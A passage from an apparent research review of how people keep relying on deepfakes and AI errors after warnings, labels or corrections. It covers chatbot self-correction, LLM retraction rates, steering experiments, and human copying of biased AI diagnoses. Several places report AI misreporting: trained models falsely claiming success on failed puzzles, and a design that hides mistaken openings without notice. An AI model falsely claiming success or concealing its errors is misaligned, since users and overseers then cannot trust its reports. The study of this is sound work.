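About 37 percent of the video's influence therefore remained after the warning. The groups were small (48, 37 and 34 people), and even if the 2.43 were exact, the margin of error on the 0.91 would put the remaining share anywhere from about 9 to 66 percent. This share can't be calculated for the first experiment, which had no unwarned group, or the third, which had no control group. In the first, warned viewers again thought Carter guiltier than the control group did (0.87 against −0.40).

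Another group in the second experiment read a warning that deepfakes exist, which did not mention the video they were about to see. The warning didn't make people more likely to think that the video was fake, but it lowered their guilt ratings to 0.73, almost as much as the specific warning did. Clark and Lewandowsky suspect that generic warnings create a general distrust of video, and advise against using them.

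Viewers who doubted the specific warning had some reason to keep believing the confession, so the researchers looked separately at those who accepted it. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned participants said the video was a deepfake. Their average guilt rating was also 0.87, and 28 of them cited the video's content as a reason for thinking Carter guilty. In the second, 47 people read one of the two warnings before the deepfake and then said it was fake. Their average rating was 0.43, which gives a residual share of about 0.30. These groups may include people who answered only "maybe yes" when asked whether the video was a deepfake, and someone who is unsure whether a confession is fake can reasonably think the man might be guilty.

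A harder problem is that the researchers invented John Carter, so they were telling people that a video of a made-up man was fake. A participant asked about his guilt might answer as a filmgoer would, saying that the villain did it while knowing that an actor played him. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that this could explain some of the video's influence. They found no sign of such confusion in participants' written explanations, but people don't always explain how they understood a question. The 37 percent may therefore overstate how far a flagged deepfake of a real person would sway viewers.

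### Attacking the witness

Discrediting ChatGPT in advance seemed to make a later debunking more effective, so discrediting the person in a deepfake might do the same for a warning. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues tested this in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026), which reports two experiments with 1,250 British adults each. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. All except the control group then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a woman says she saw a local politician driving the car. Before watching, half of the viewers read a warning that the clip had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was therefore likely to be false.

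The first experiment varied the woman's accent. British viewers found her more reliable with an Indian accent than with a British one, and thought Whittaker guiltier after watching that version. They were also less likely to think it was a deepfake, perhaps because flaws in an artificial voice are easier to hear in a familiar accent. The researchers had expected viewers to find her less credible with the Indian accent, since earlier research had found a bias of this kind.

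In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The warning and the unflattering introduction each lowered guilt ratings, but the warning lowered them less when viewers had heard the unflattering introduction. The published test statistics imply that, after the warning, the clip kept about two-thirds of its influence when the woman was introduced as a doctor and about four-fifths when she was introduced as a socialite. Together, the warning and the unflattering introduction removed only about half of the influence the clip had on unwarned viewers who were told she was a doctor.

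The same calculation shows that warned viewers thought Whittaker less guilty when the voiceover attacked the woman's character. Her character would have made no difference if they had fully accepted the warning, because she never said any of it. Many of them were apparently still treating her as a witness. Some may have doubted the warning, which didn't say outright that the accusation was false. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues don't recommend such attacks, because they damage the reputation of someone whose likeness has already been misused.

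Retractions worked less well here than in the studies of John, the man who supposedly kicked his dog, where they removed most of the damage to his reputation. The researchers suggest that the accusation against Whittaker is harder to discard because it answers a question about a particular event, and without it nobody knows who was driving the car. This explanation fits the model-updating account.

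### Fact-checks after the video

In both sets of deepfake experiments, participants saw the warning before the video. Studies that showed fact-checks after the video had mixed results on how well the fact-checks repair a politician's reputation.

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, showed 2,085 people fake material that implicated an innocent politician in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. The fake videos, whether made with AI or ordinary editing, worsened people's attitudes towards the politician and made them less willing to vote for him or her. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and in some cases eliminated it.

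*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults, led by Michael Hameleers, a communication researcher at the University of Amsterdam. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the people who stormed the US Capitol, and the Dutch one showed a moderate Christian Democrat attacking immigrants. Most viewers found the videos hard to believe but still thought less of the politicians. A fact-check straight after the video lowered belief in it further but didn't repair the politician's reputation. General advice before the video on how to spot false news had almost no effect. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week.

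The results may disagree partly because of what the fact-checks corrected. Those in the Hameleers experiment refuted the statements in the video point by point. Showing that a fake Pelosi's statements about the Capitol riot are wrong may do little to repair the real Pelosi's reputation, which depends on whether she made them at all. Viewers in that experiment had also mostly recognized the videos as fake already, so they had less to learn from a fact-check.

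Corrections seem to work better when the false claim is about the world rather than a person. One online experiment with 879 people used an AI-generated video claiming that volcanoes emit more carbon dioxide than humans do. Corrections reduced reliance on the video by 0.83 standard deviations, according to preliminary results in *Identifying the Cognitive and Affective Dynamics of Correcting Climate Misinformation* by Göbel, Huff and colleagues.

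### Labels that say only "AI-generated"

Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require labels on some AI-generated content. These labels identify content as AI-generated but don't mark it as false. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested whether such labels make people discount what they read. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as colleges paying student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

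The messages moved people's support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly everyone believed the labels, but the labels had no significant effect on how much people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the persuasive effect by 0.11 points, and the margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about 1.7 points.

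This is weak evidence of lingering reliance, because the researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages by hand, so ignoring the label was not a mistake. Calling the model an expert may also have made the label sound like a recommendation. The data date from 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

Labels had more effect on misleading images. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with AI-generated images that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as misleading. A plain "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations in the first experiment, and a label that also said the image could mislead people reduced it by 0.34 in the second. An image is often the only evidence that an event took place, so learning that AI generated it removes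 the reason to believe the event happened, whereas an argument about college sports doesn't depend on its author in the same way.

Even for images, the plain label hardly changed how willing people said they were to share the post. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a nationally representative British sample, where labels made content seem less accurate but had few wider effects.

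### When the flagged content is true

A retraction or a fake-content label can also be wrong. An AI assistant might withdraw a correct figure, or a platform might flag a genuine video as fake, and people who trust the notice will reject something true.

Clark and Lewandowsky told some participants that a real video of the actor playing John Carter confessing was a deepfake. The average guilt rating was 2.18 without a warning and 1.29 with the false warning. The control group's average was −0.29, so the false warning removed about 36 percent of the real video's influence. The same warning removed about 63 percent of the deepfake's influence, but the experiment was too small to establish that the warning affected the fake video more than the real one. In the experiment with the vegan influencer, a false warning lowered the average rating from 2.00 to 1.56, not a significant change.

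Unlike these false warnings, which came before the video, the ones in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023) came after it, so this study is the closest match to a mistaken retraction. The researchers showed 788 Dutch adults a genuine video of the politician Frans Timmermans promoting the European Green Deal, the EU's climate programme. Some participants then read a fabricated fact-check, either immediately or three days later. It said either that the video contained inaccurate claims or that it was a deepfake.

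Both versions of the fact-check made the genuine video less credible, and people who read one immediately still found the video less credible three days later. In a pilot study with 108 people, the drop was from 4.37 to about 3.8 on a seven-point scale. Participants found the deepfake accusation harder to believe than the milder one, but it reduced the video's credibility just as much. Delaying the fact-check by three days didn't weaken its effect, although the control group's ratings had also declined.

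The false fact-checks did not significantly change support for the Green Deal. People can doubt a video about a policy without changing their opinion of the policy, which most of them probably held before they saw the video. The effect on credibility is also somewhat uncertain, because two groups that had seen the same material at that point differed significantly in how credible they found the video.

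Even an accurate AI label can make people doubt true content. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that readers doubted headlines with that label even when they were true, because they assumed that AI had written the whole story. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, surveyed 1,354 people who judged news posts with pictures. Labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe the claims they illustrated, whether those claims were false or true.

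The labels also affected unlabelled posts. People became more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made pictures, apparently because they relied on the labels to decide what to doubt. If an AI assistant withdraws some of its wrong answers, its users may likewise see the lack of a notice on its other answers as a sign that those are right.

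## What happens when a chatbot corrects its own answer?

In the experiments on deepfakes and ChatGPT's article, the notices never came from the AI system that had made the content. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) is the closest direct test of self-correction. A chatbot tells people a health myth, and then either the chatbot or another source corrects it.

### A chatbot that repeats a health myth

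Sen and Lee recruited 120 native English speakers online to chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT-4o for small talk. After some small talk, the conversation turned to health and Drew stated a common myth, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. Participants rated how strongly they believed the statement from 1 to 7, then went back to small talk.

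One group then got the correction from a webpage, one from Drew, and one from "Dr. Kerry", a second chatbot presented as an expert. The correction was more than a bare retraction, because it gave evidence against the myth and invited people to reflect on their reasons for believing it. Participants then rated the myth again and also rated Drew.

| Who corrected the myth | Fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
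|---|---|---|---|
| Webpage | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |

The drop in belief did not differ significantly among the three groups, but the ratings of Drew did. People trusted Drew about 0.8 points more (roughly 0.6 standard deviations) when it had corrected itself, and the difference in how they rated its expertise was almost as large. In their written answers, several people in the self-correction group took the admission as a sign of honesty. Some people in the other groups turned against Drew, including one who decided that its friendliness had been a cover for lying.

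Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction preserves a chatbot's credibility, but they didn't have participants rate Drew before the error or include a group in which Drew made no error. Trust was higher after self-correction than after the other two corrections, but without those comparisons we can't tell whether self-correction maintained trust, increased it or only reduced the loss. In the self-correction group, Drew also explained the evidence itself, which gave it an extra chance to seem well informed. A version in which Drew corrects somebody else's mistake would help separate the effect of admitting an error from the effect of sounding well informed.

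### How much of the myth was left?

Sen and Lee also say that the three corrections worked equally well, but their data can't establish this. By their own calculation, 120 people gave them an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between the groups, so they could easily miss smaller ones. Judging by the published statistics, they analysed only 102 people (33 in each chatbot group and 36 in the webpage group), and they don't explain what happened to the other 18. With groups of that size, the margin of error for the difference between Drew and Dr. Kerry runs from about 1.1 points in Dr. Kerry's favour to 0.7 in Drew's. A one-point difference would be more than a third of the whole effect.

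The experiment also didn't measure lingering reliance. It had no group that heard the myth without a correction and no group that never heard it, so it gives neither M nor C for the residual share. Many participants had probably heard that spinach is full of iron before they talked to Drew, so part of the fall probably came from undoing a belief that Drew hadn't caused. A fall of 2.79 points would take someone from 6 to about 3.2, which could be above or below the answer of someone who had never talked to Drew.

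The timing and the question both favoured the corrections. Participants gave their second rating in the same session, about the sentence they had just discussed. Someone can reject that sentence and still buy spinach a week later for a relative who is short of iron. The warehouse-fire experiments found that the retracted claim still influenced this kind of inference.

### Does rapport make a correction work better?

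Sen and Lee had Drew make small talk to test whether a correction works better when it comes from a chatbot the user has grown to like. In the self-correction group, people who said they had shared more about themselves with Drew also changed their minds more about the myth (a correlation of 0.38). In the other two groups, the correlation was close to zero. Sen and Lee infer that rapport strengthens a correction, but only if the chatbot that built the rapport delivers it.

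A correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 15 percent of the variation between people. The gap between the self-correction and expert groups was barely significant (p = 0.045), and the same test for the webpage group gives a non-significant result (p of about 0.09). People also seem to have answered the questions about rapport after the correction, so a convincing correction may have made them feel closer to Drew, rather than closeness making the correction more convincing.

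The paper also gives a much stronger but probably misleading figure: four measures of the relationship explained 82.5 percent of the variation in belief change. This figure matches the published test statistic only if the regression had no constant term. In that case, the percentage measures distance from zero instead of from the group's average, and predicting the same fall in belief for everyone would score about 75 percent. By the usual calculation, the four measures explain roughly 30 percent.

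Self-correction did no better than the other methods on average. If the effect of rapport is real, then, people who felt little connection with Drew must have changed their minds less than they would have with a webpage or Dr. Kerry. The sales manager may also feel little connection with her assistant, since she consults it for renewal rates and not for company.

### A bot that corrects other people

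Tang, Burston and colleagues (2025), in *Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation and Corrections*, ran a much larger experiment. The participants were 1,576 American parents whose children had not completed the vaccine course against human papillomavirus (HPV), a virus that can cause cancer. Except for a control group that saw nothing, they read a mock Reddit thread in which someone claimed that the vaccine raises the risk of multiple sclerosis and other autoimmune diseases. Either a bot called "AI_checker" or an ordinary user then posted a correction, in identical words. Because the bot corrected other people's claims, the experiment bears on self-correction only by analogy.

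On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores mean rejecting the false claim more firmly, the control group averaged 3.26. Parents who saw the bot's correction averaged 3.53, which was significantly higher than the control group. Those who saw the user's correction averaged 3.34, which was not significantly higher. The scores for the two corrections did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that bots correct false claims better than users do. Only 46 to 60 percent of parents could say afterwards who had posted the correction. Neither correction changed parents' attitudes to the vaccine.

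In other versions of the thread, a new user answered the correction with a second false claim, that children who aren't having sex don't need a vaccine against a sexually transmitted virus. Either the thread ended there, the bot repeated its first correction, or the bot or a user answered the new claim directly. None of these endings made a significant difference to either belief, and the bot did no better by addressing the new claim than by repeating itself.

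Tang and colleagues suggest that people's beliefs became fixed once a second false claim appeared, but their averages also allow a less dramatic explanation. On the first claim, parents who had also read the second still averaged between 3.42 and 3.50, well within the margin of error of the 3.53 for a single correction by the bot. The first correction may still have helped, but slightly too little to detect. On the second claim, parents who read it with no correction averaged 3.60, and the control group averaged 3.58. The claim had persuaded hardly anyone, so the corrections had little effect to undo.

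### Is it good to keep trusting a chatbot that was wrong?

Trust that survives an error benefits a company that sells a companion chatbot, but whether it benefits the user depends on how often the chatbot is wrong and how many of its errors it corrects. One of Sen and Lee's participants concluded that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". But Drew hadn't learned anything, since the researchers had planned both the myth and the correction.

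An invented example shows how this can mislead. Two assistants each give 100 answers. The first gets 5 wrong and never corrects itself, so 95 percent of its answers are right. The second gets 20 wrong and corrects 10 of them. Of its 90 uncorrected answers, 80 are right, or 89 percent. If people trust an assistant more each time it corrects itself, they will come to trust the second one more, although its uncorrected answers are wrong more than twice as often. This is plausible, because in earlier work by Bluvstein and colleagues, cited by Sen and Lee, people found agents that corrected their own errors more capable than agents that made none.

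Drew made one mistake, and repeated mistakes may be harder to forgive. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people bid an average of 27 cents to use an AI tool after seeing it make one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Sen and Lee also cite research on robots in which no apology, explanation or promise fully restored trust after repeated failures. That loss of trust is what a careful user should want, but it requires noticing the errors. When nobody told participants the right answers, an assistant that always argued for the wrong one still persuaded them 48 percent of the time, as Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

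Honest self-corrections could supply some of that missing feedback, but a chatbot can also earn trust by apologizing without correcting anything. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) found that in students' real conversations with ChatGPT, apologies for errors were the best predictor that a student would keep going. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) found that when users disputed a claim, models maintained it in 58.7 percent of replies that contained an apology, compared with 68.1 percent of those that didn't.

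Some designers deliberately hide corrections. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes the first few words of a reply and another completes it. If the opening is doubtful, one set of instructions has the second model change course smoothly without explaining the mistake. Another has it treat an absurd opening as a deliberate joke. This may keep the conversation pleasant, but a reader who believed the opening gets no clear notice that it was wrong. *Features as Rewards* requires a retraction to identify what it withdraws, so these replies wouldn't count as retractions by that standard.

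### How often do models retract without being asked?

Sen and Lee scripted Drew's correction, but outside the laboratory a chatbot has to produce its own. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, measured how often language models do this unprompted. They counted a retraction when a model acknowledged, right after giving an answer, that the answer was wrong or didn't meet the request. The study provides direct evidence about AI systems withdrawing their own answers, but each retraction came in the same reply as the answer, before anyone could have acted on it.

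The method begins with questions that models often get wrong. One set asks for a person with a given profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City. The other gives a celebrity's lesser-known parent and asks for a child of that parent. If the model names Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, the researchers ask it separately where she was born. They keep the wrong answer for the test only if the model's reply contradicts it, so that the model has the information to catch the error. They then show the model the original question followed by its wrong answer and let it continue writing.

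The table gives the share of these wrong answers that each model retracted. The number in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.

| Model | Profession and birthplace | Celebrity's parent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% | 3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | not reported |

The three small models rarely retracted a correct answer. In the birthplace test, between 88 and 99 percent of the answers they retracted were wrong. Their problem was failing to retract wrong answers.

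Small changes in wording moved the retraction rates a great deal, so they shouldn't be taken as fixed properties of these models. Llama 3.1 8B retracted 46 percent of its wrong birthplace answers when the question began with "Can you name", but only 6 percent when it ended with "Just name one". This is partly because the model usually stopped writing as soon as it had given a name. Adding "is" after the name forced it to continue, and the share of wrong answers it retracted rose from 26 to 57 percent.

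### What makes a model take back an answer?

A model might not retract a wrong answer because it represents the answer as true at that moment, or because it represents the answer as false but doesn't report this. Yang and Jia tried to distinguish these explanations using the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to distinguish true from false answers to 2,400 general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the activations just after the model's own answers in the retraction test.

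The probe was poor at identifying which of these answers were wrong, but much better at predicting which ones the model would retract. Yang and Jia call what it measures the model's internal belief. On this account, a model that can correctly say where Hillary Clinton was born still treats her as a correct answer while it is writing, so it doesn't retract her name. Two measures of ordinary uncertainty, how widely the model spread probability over possible words and how much its answers varied between attempts, predicted retraction barely better than chance.

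To test whether this belief causes retraction, the researchers changed it directly, using a technique called steering. They subtracted the average activations for false answers from the average for true ones to get a direction from "false" to "true". Pushing the activations towards "false" at the end of an answer made all three small models retract more than 70 percent of the time, while pushing them towards "true" brought retractions close to zero.

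This is good evidence that the direction controls retraction, since it came from separate questions unrelated to retraction. But steering didn't make the models better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the birthplace test, where right and wrong answers were about equally common, only about half of the answers retracted after steering were wrong, so the models retracted correct answers nearly as often as wrong ones. Steering became useful only when a second probe first classified each answer as right or wrong. Llama 3.1 8B then retracted 74 percent of its wrong answers, and 81 percent of the answers it retracted were wrong.

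Training the same model on examples labelled as correct or incorrect worked slightly better. The model then retracted 85 percent of its wrong birthplace answers, 78 percent of its retractions were justified, and its internal belief matched the truth more closely.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found another influence: whose error it appears to be. He inserted the same mistake either into the user's message or into the model's own unfinished answer, and compared how often the model still reached the right result. His measure, the blind spot, is

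blind spot = 1 − (success when the error is the model's own / success when it is the user's)

A model that recovers from 80 percent of the user's errors and 40 percent of its own has a blind spot of 0.5. The average across 14 models was 0.645. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot, much as "is" helped in Yang and Jia's test. This again suggests that the models could often correct themselves but tended not to start. Tsui attributes this to training examples, which seldom include an answer that goes wrong and then recovers. He also warns that the size of the blind spot reflects the errors he planted. When he used real mistakes that models had made and failed to correct, the models caught between 4 and 11 percent of those mistakes when they were presented as a user's.

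### Do newer models admit more of their errors?

Yang and Jia tested only models from 2024. They left out reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, because such models often interrupt their own output with statements that something is wrong. Tsui found that the blind spot in reasoning models was small and sometimes reversed. He could test only a few ordinary commercial models, and measured a blind spot of 0.525 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.414 for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.

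Reasoning models often recheck an answer without changing it. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), three open reasoning models proposed an answer five to nine times on average before they finished, but in 84 to 89 percent of cases they proposed the same answer every time. Keeping the first answer is not a fault if it was right. When a model does change its answer before it finishes, it prevents an error rather than retracting one.

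Anthropic reported in May 2026 that its Claude Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely than the previous version to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. This is a large improvement in something close to self-correction, but flagging a flaw when handing over the code is a warning rather than a correction, and the model still has to tell the user about any flaws it finds later.

Such progress may not carry over from one version to the next. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, using the same procedure and rewarding only correct solutions. The finished models solved between 34 and 49 percent of the puzzles. They admitted between 26 and 90 percent of their failures and falsely claimed success in 9 to 28 percent. Tiny differences in how the computer rounded numbers during training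 could determine whether a model usually admitted its failures.

Feng and colleagues think this happens because a failed attempt earned the same reward whether or not the model admitted the failure. They got more consistent results by penalising the model for drifting from its original way of responding when it failed, though the small models then solved fewer puzzles. A new version of a model may therefore match the old one's test scores but be far less likely to tell users when it has failed, and developers would detect the change only by measuring admissions separately.

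## Do people keep an AI's errors after it is shown to be unreliable or taken away?

Someone who uses an AI system repeatedly may learn a way of making decisions from it, as well as individual claims. Suppose the assistant got its 84 percent by counting cancelled contracts as renewals, and the sales manager, after watching it do this for months, had begun counting the same way. If she is told that the assistant is unreliable, she might stop trusting it but still use its counting method in decisions she makes without it. Telling her that cancelled contracts aren't renewals might correct her method without changing how readily she accepts the assistant's next answer.

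The experiments on learned habits are only analogous to retraction, because the researchers switched an AI off without telling participants which advice had been wrong.

### Copying a biased AI

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) describes experiments in which people diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture was a grid of dark and light cells, and a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark. (Half of the participants used the opposite rule.) For some participants, a simulated AI labelled each sample. It was right about all samples except those with 40 percent dark cells, which it always called positive. These mistakes were easy to see, and people working alone misjudged such samples only about 6 percent of the time.

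In the second of three experiments, 199 people judged 60 samples, about half of them with the AI's help. Everyone then judged 25 more without it. While the AI was on, the people using it misjudged 35 percent of the critical samples, compared with 6 percent in the control group. After it went off, they misjudged 18 percent, compared with 5 percent. The formula for the residual share gives the part of the AI's influence that outlasted it:

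(0.18 − 0.05) / (0.35 − 0.06) = 0.13 / 0.29, or about 0.45

The third experiment had 197 participants. Those who began with the AI misjudged 37 percent of the critical samples with its help and 33 percent after it was removed, a drop that was not statistically significant. Practicing alone first didn't protect the other group, whose error rate rose from 7 to 37 percent when they started using the AI. If that 7 percent is taken as the baseline, about 87 percent of the AI's influence on the first group remained after it was removed.

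Participants may have kept making the AI's errors because they had learned its rule, or because they were slow to start paying attention again once it was gone. The AI's labels fit a simple rule, which was to call a sample positive if more than about a third of its cells were dark. To test whether people had learned this rule, the researchers added samples that were exactly half dark, which the AI had never labelled. In the third experiment, people who had already used the AI put 74 percent of these samples in the category the rule implied, compared with 53 percent for people who had not yet used it. The second experiment found a smaller difference in the same direction. Learning the rule would explain these differences better than inattention would.

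People probably differed widely in ways the averages don't show. In the unaided part of the second experiment, individual error rates had a standard deviation of 0.31 around an average of 0.18. That is close to the largest standard deviation possible with that average, so a minority of participants must have copied the AI often while most rarely did.

In the third experiment, this happened even though 81 percent of participants said they had detected mistakes in the AI's advice. Participants in that experiment who found the AI more accurate or helpful made no more errors than others, although they had in the first two experiments. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) found similar copying in other tasks. People who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves, in a range of domains and with several kinds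 of system, including a popular image generator.

### Medical students

Medical students kept making a biased AI's errors after it was turned off, despite their training. Vicente, Matute and two colleagues tested 86 of them on a similar task in 2025, and *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the published results. Without the AI, students who had used it misjudged 26 percent of the critical samples, compared with 1 percent in the control group, which had never used it. They also put 76 percent of the half-dark samples in the category that matched the AI's bias, compared with 39 percent in the control group. They did slightly better than the control group on the remaining samples, misjudging about 0 percent compared with 2 percent.

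One learned rule could explain both the harm and the slight benefit. Someone who calls a sample positive when at least a third of its cells are dark will get the samples with 40 percent dark cells wrong, but is also less likely to miss a sample with 60 percent.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues object to the original statistical tests, which treated every answer as independent even though each student gave several. A student who has learned the AI's rule will tend to make the same mistake each time, so five such answers are not five separate pieces of evidence. The spread between participants in the 2023 experiment implies that five answers from one person carried about as much information as one and a half independent answers. The objection doesn't apply to that experiment, though, because its tests used one average per person for each block of samples.

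The objection probably doesn't overturn the main results for the medical students. If each group had 43 students and, in the worst case, each student gave the same answer to every sample of a given kind, the differences of 25 and 37 percentage points would still be more than three times their standard errors. Under the same assumptions, the two-point advantage on the other samples would be only about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

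All of these tests took place in the same session as the AI's advice, so they don't show whether the habit would last. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen that followed people for two months. It divided 375 people who held false beliefs about psychology into three equal groups. One group talked with an AI that tried to correct the false belief, one read a textbook passage, and one had a neutral conversation with an AI. Immediately afterwards, belief was 37 points lower on a 100-point scale in the group the AI had tried to correct than in the neutral group. Two months later, it was still 21 points lower. The gap narrowed because belief fell by about 10 points in the neutral group and rose by about 6 in the corrected group. One conversation with an AI can therefore affect beliefs for months, but these conversations corrected false beliefs, and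 a copied diagnostic error may fade at a different rate.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether a warning stops people from copying the errors. They used the same tissue task in three experiments. Participants judged 60 samples with the AI and then 25 without it. The AI was wrong about 10 of the 60, or 17 percent.

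In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80 percent were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third also had a control group that read the warning but never got the AI's help. The table shows the share of critical samples that each group misjudged. The figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the task.

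| Experiment | What participants read beforehand | First phase | Second phase, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI is wrong 20% of the time | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 1 | AI is right 80% of the time | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 2 | General warning | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 2 | No warning | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 3 | General warning | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 3 | No warning | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 3 | General warning, never had AI help | 0.04 | 0.06 |

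In the first experiment, the unaided error rates of 0.07, 0.13 and 0.19 did not differ significantly (p = 0.129). The only significant difference between two groups came in the second half of the AI-assisted phase, when people who had read about the 20 percent error rate made fewer mistakes than those who had read nothing. The "20 percent wrong" and "80 percent right" groups never differed significantly. Vicente and Matute recommend that developers emphasise an AI's error rate over its accuracy, but this experiment only weakly supports that advice.

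In the second experiment, the warned group made significantly fewer errors across the two phases. In the unaided phase of the third, the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI's help, and the warned group did not. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced copying, but testing that requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups directly, and they did not differ significantly.

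The evidence that the warnings reduced errors is stronger when the three experiments are combined. By a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, people who got the "20 percent wrong" or general warning had an unaided error rate about 12 percentage points lower than people who got no information, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The warnings did not measurably change how people judged the half-dark samples in the first two experiments, so there is no sign that they stopped people from extending the AI's rule to new cases.

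These warnings may work by discouraging people from following the AI, which leaves them with less to unlearn. That fits the second experiment, where warned participants followed fewer of the bad recommendations from the start. In the third, warned participants followed the AI almost as often as unwarned ones but seemed less influenced by it once it was gone. By the same formula as before, about 32 percent of the AI's influence remained in the warned group after the AI was removed, compared with 58 percent in the unwarned group, though this difference could be due to chance.

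People can also know how often an AI is wrong without knowing which answers are wrong. In the first experiment, students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy later estimated that it was wrong 22 percent of the time. They were closer to the true figure than either of the other groups, yet they had copied the most errors. A notice such as "the AI's labels are wrong for samples with slightly more light cells than dark" might therefore help more than a figure for its overall accuracy. In their six experiments, Vicente and Matute never tested retraction directly by giving participants such a notice between the two phases.

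### Does seeing errors change reliance on the next answer?

People could check the AI's labels in the tissue task by looking carefully, but they often ask an AI about things they can't check. Jones and colleagues gave participants 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. The questions were hard, and people in a preliminary study got only 47 percent right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that argued for one of the answers. Over the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong. The fifth conversation tested how this record affected how persuasive it was.

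In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. The second was the same but without feedback. The third varied both feedback and the assistant's record, and the same pattern appeared. With feedback, people sided with a previously helpful assistant 67 percent of the time and an unhelpful one 21 percent of the time. Without feedback, they sided with the helpful assistant 38 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 percent of the time, and the assistant's record made no reliable difference.

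People therefore adjust how much they rely on an AI if someone tells them promptly when it is wrong. Reliance was high from the start and fell after errors, but it didn't grow much after correct answers. Participants may simply have learned whether the advice tended to be right, without judging the assistant's character or reasoning. In the third experiment, a good record did not increase the assistant's persuasiveness significantly more than it increased that of a one-line hint stating an answer.

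The feedback resembles a series of corrections, since it identified wrong answers soon after the assistant had argued for them. But Jones and colleagues measured how much people relied on the assistant's next answer, not whether they later went back to the answers marked wrong, so the result concerns trust in the assistant.

Feedback may also change the habits people take away from an AI. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed data from 221 medical students who had practised diagnosis with an AI's advice. Some learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right. In a later unaided test, these students correctly answered 56 percent of the cases that followed a hidden rule, compared with 48 and 46 percent in two groups without feedback. But the correct answer to all these cases was "positive", so the students may only have become more willing to say "positive". They did worse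 than the other groups on the remaining cases, and their overall score was about the same.

### Most reports of trust don't move

People's stated opinion of an AI often stays the same after they see it get one more answer right or wrong. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each completed 30 trials using AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. On each trial, they saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was correct, and rated how likely the AI was to be right in future.

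The researchers compared these ratings with a standard rule for learning from successes and failures. If someone starts with an estimate p and gives it as much weight as S earlier observations, then after c correct answers and f errors the estimate should be

(S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

For example, someone who starts at 70 percent with a weight of 10 should drop to 7/11, or about 64 percent, after one error and rise to 8/11, or about 73 percent, after one correct answer.

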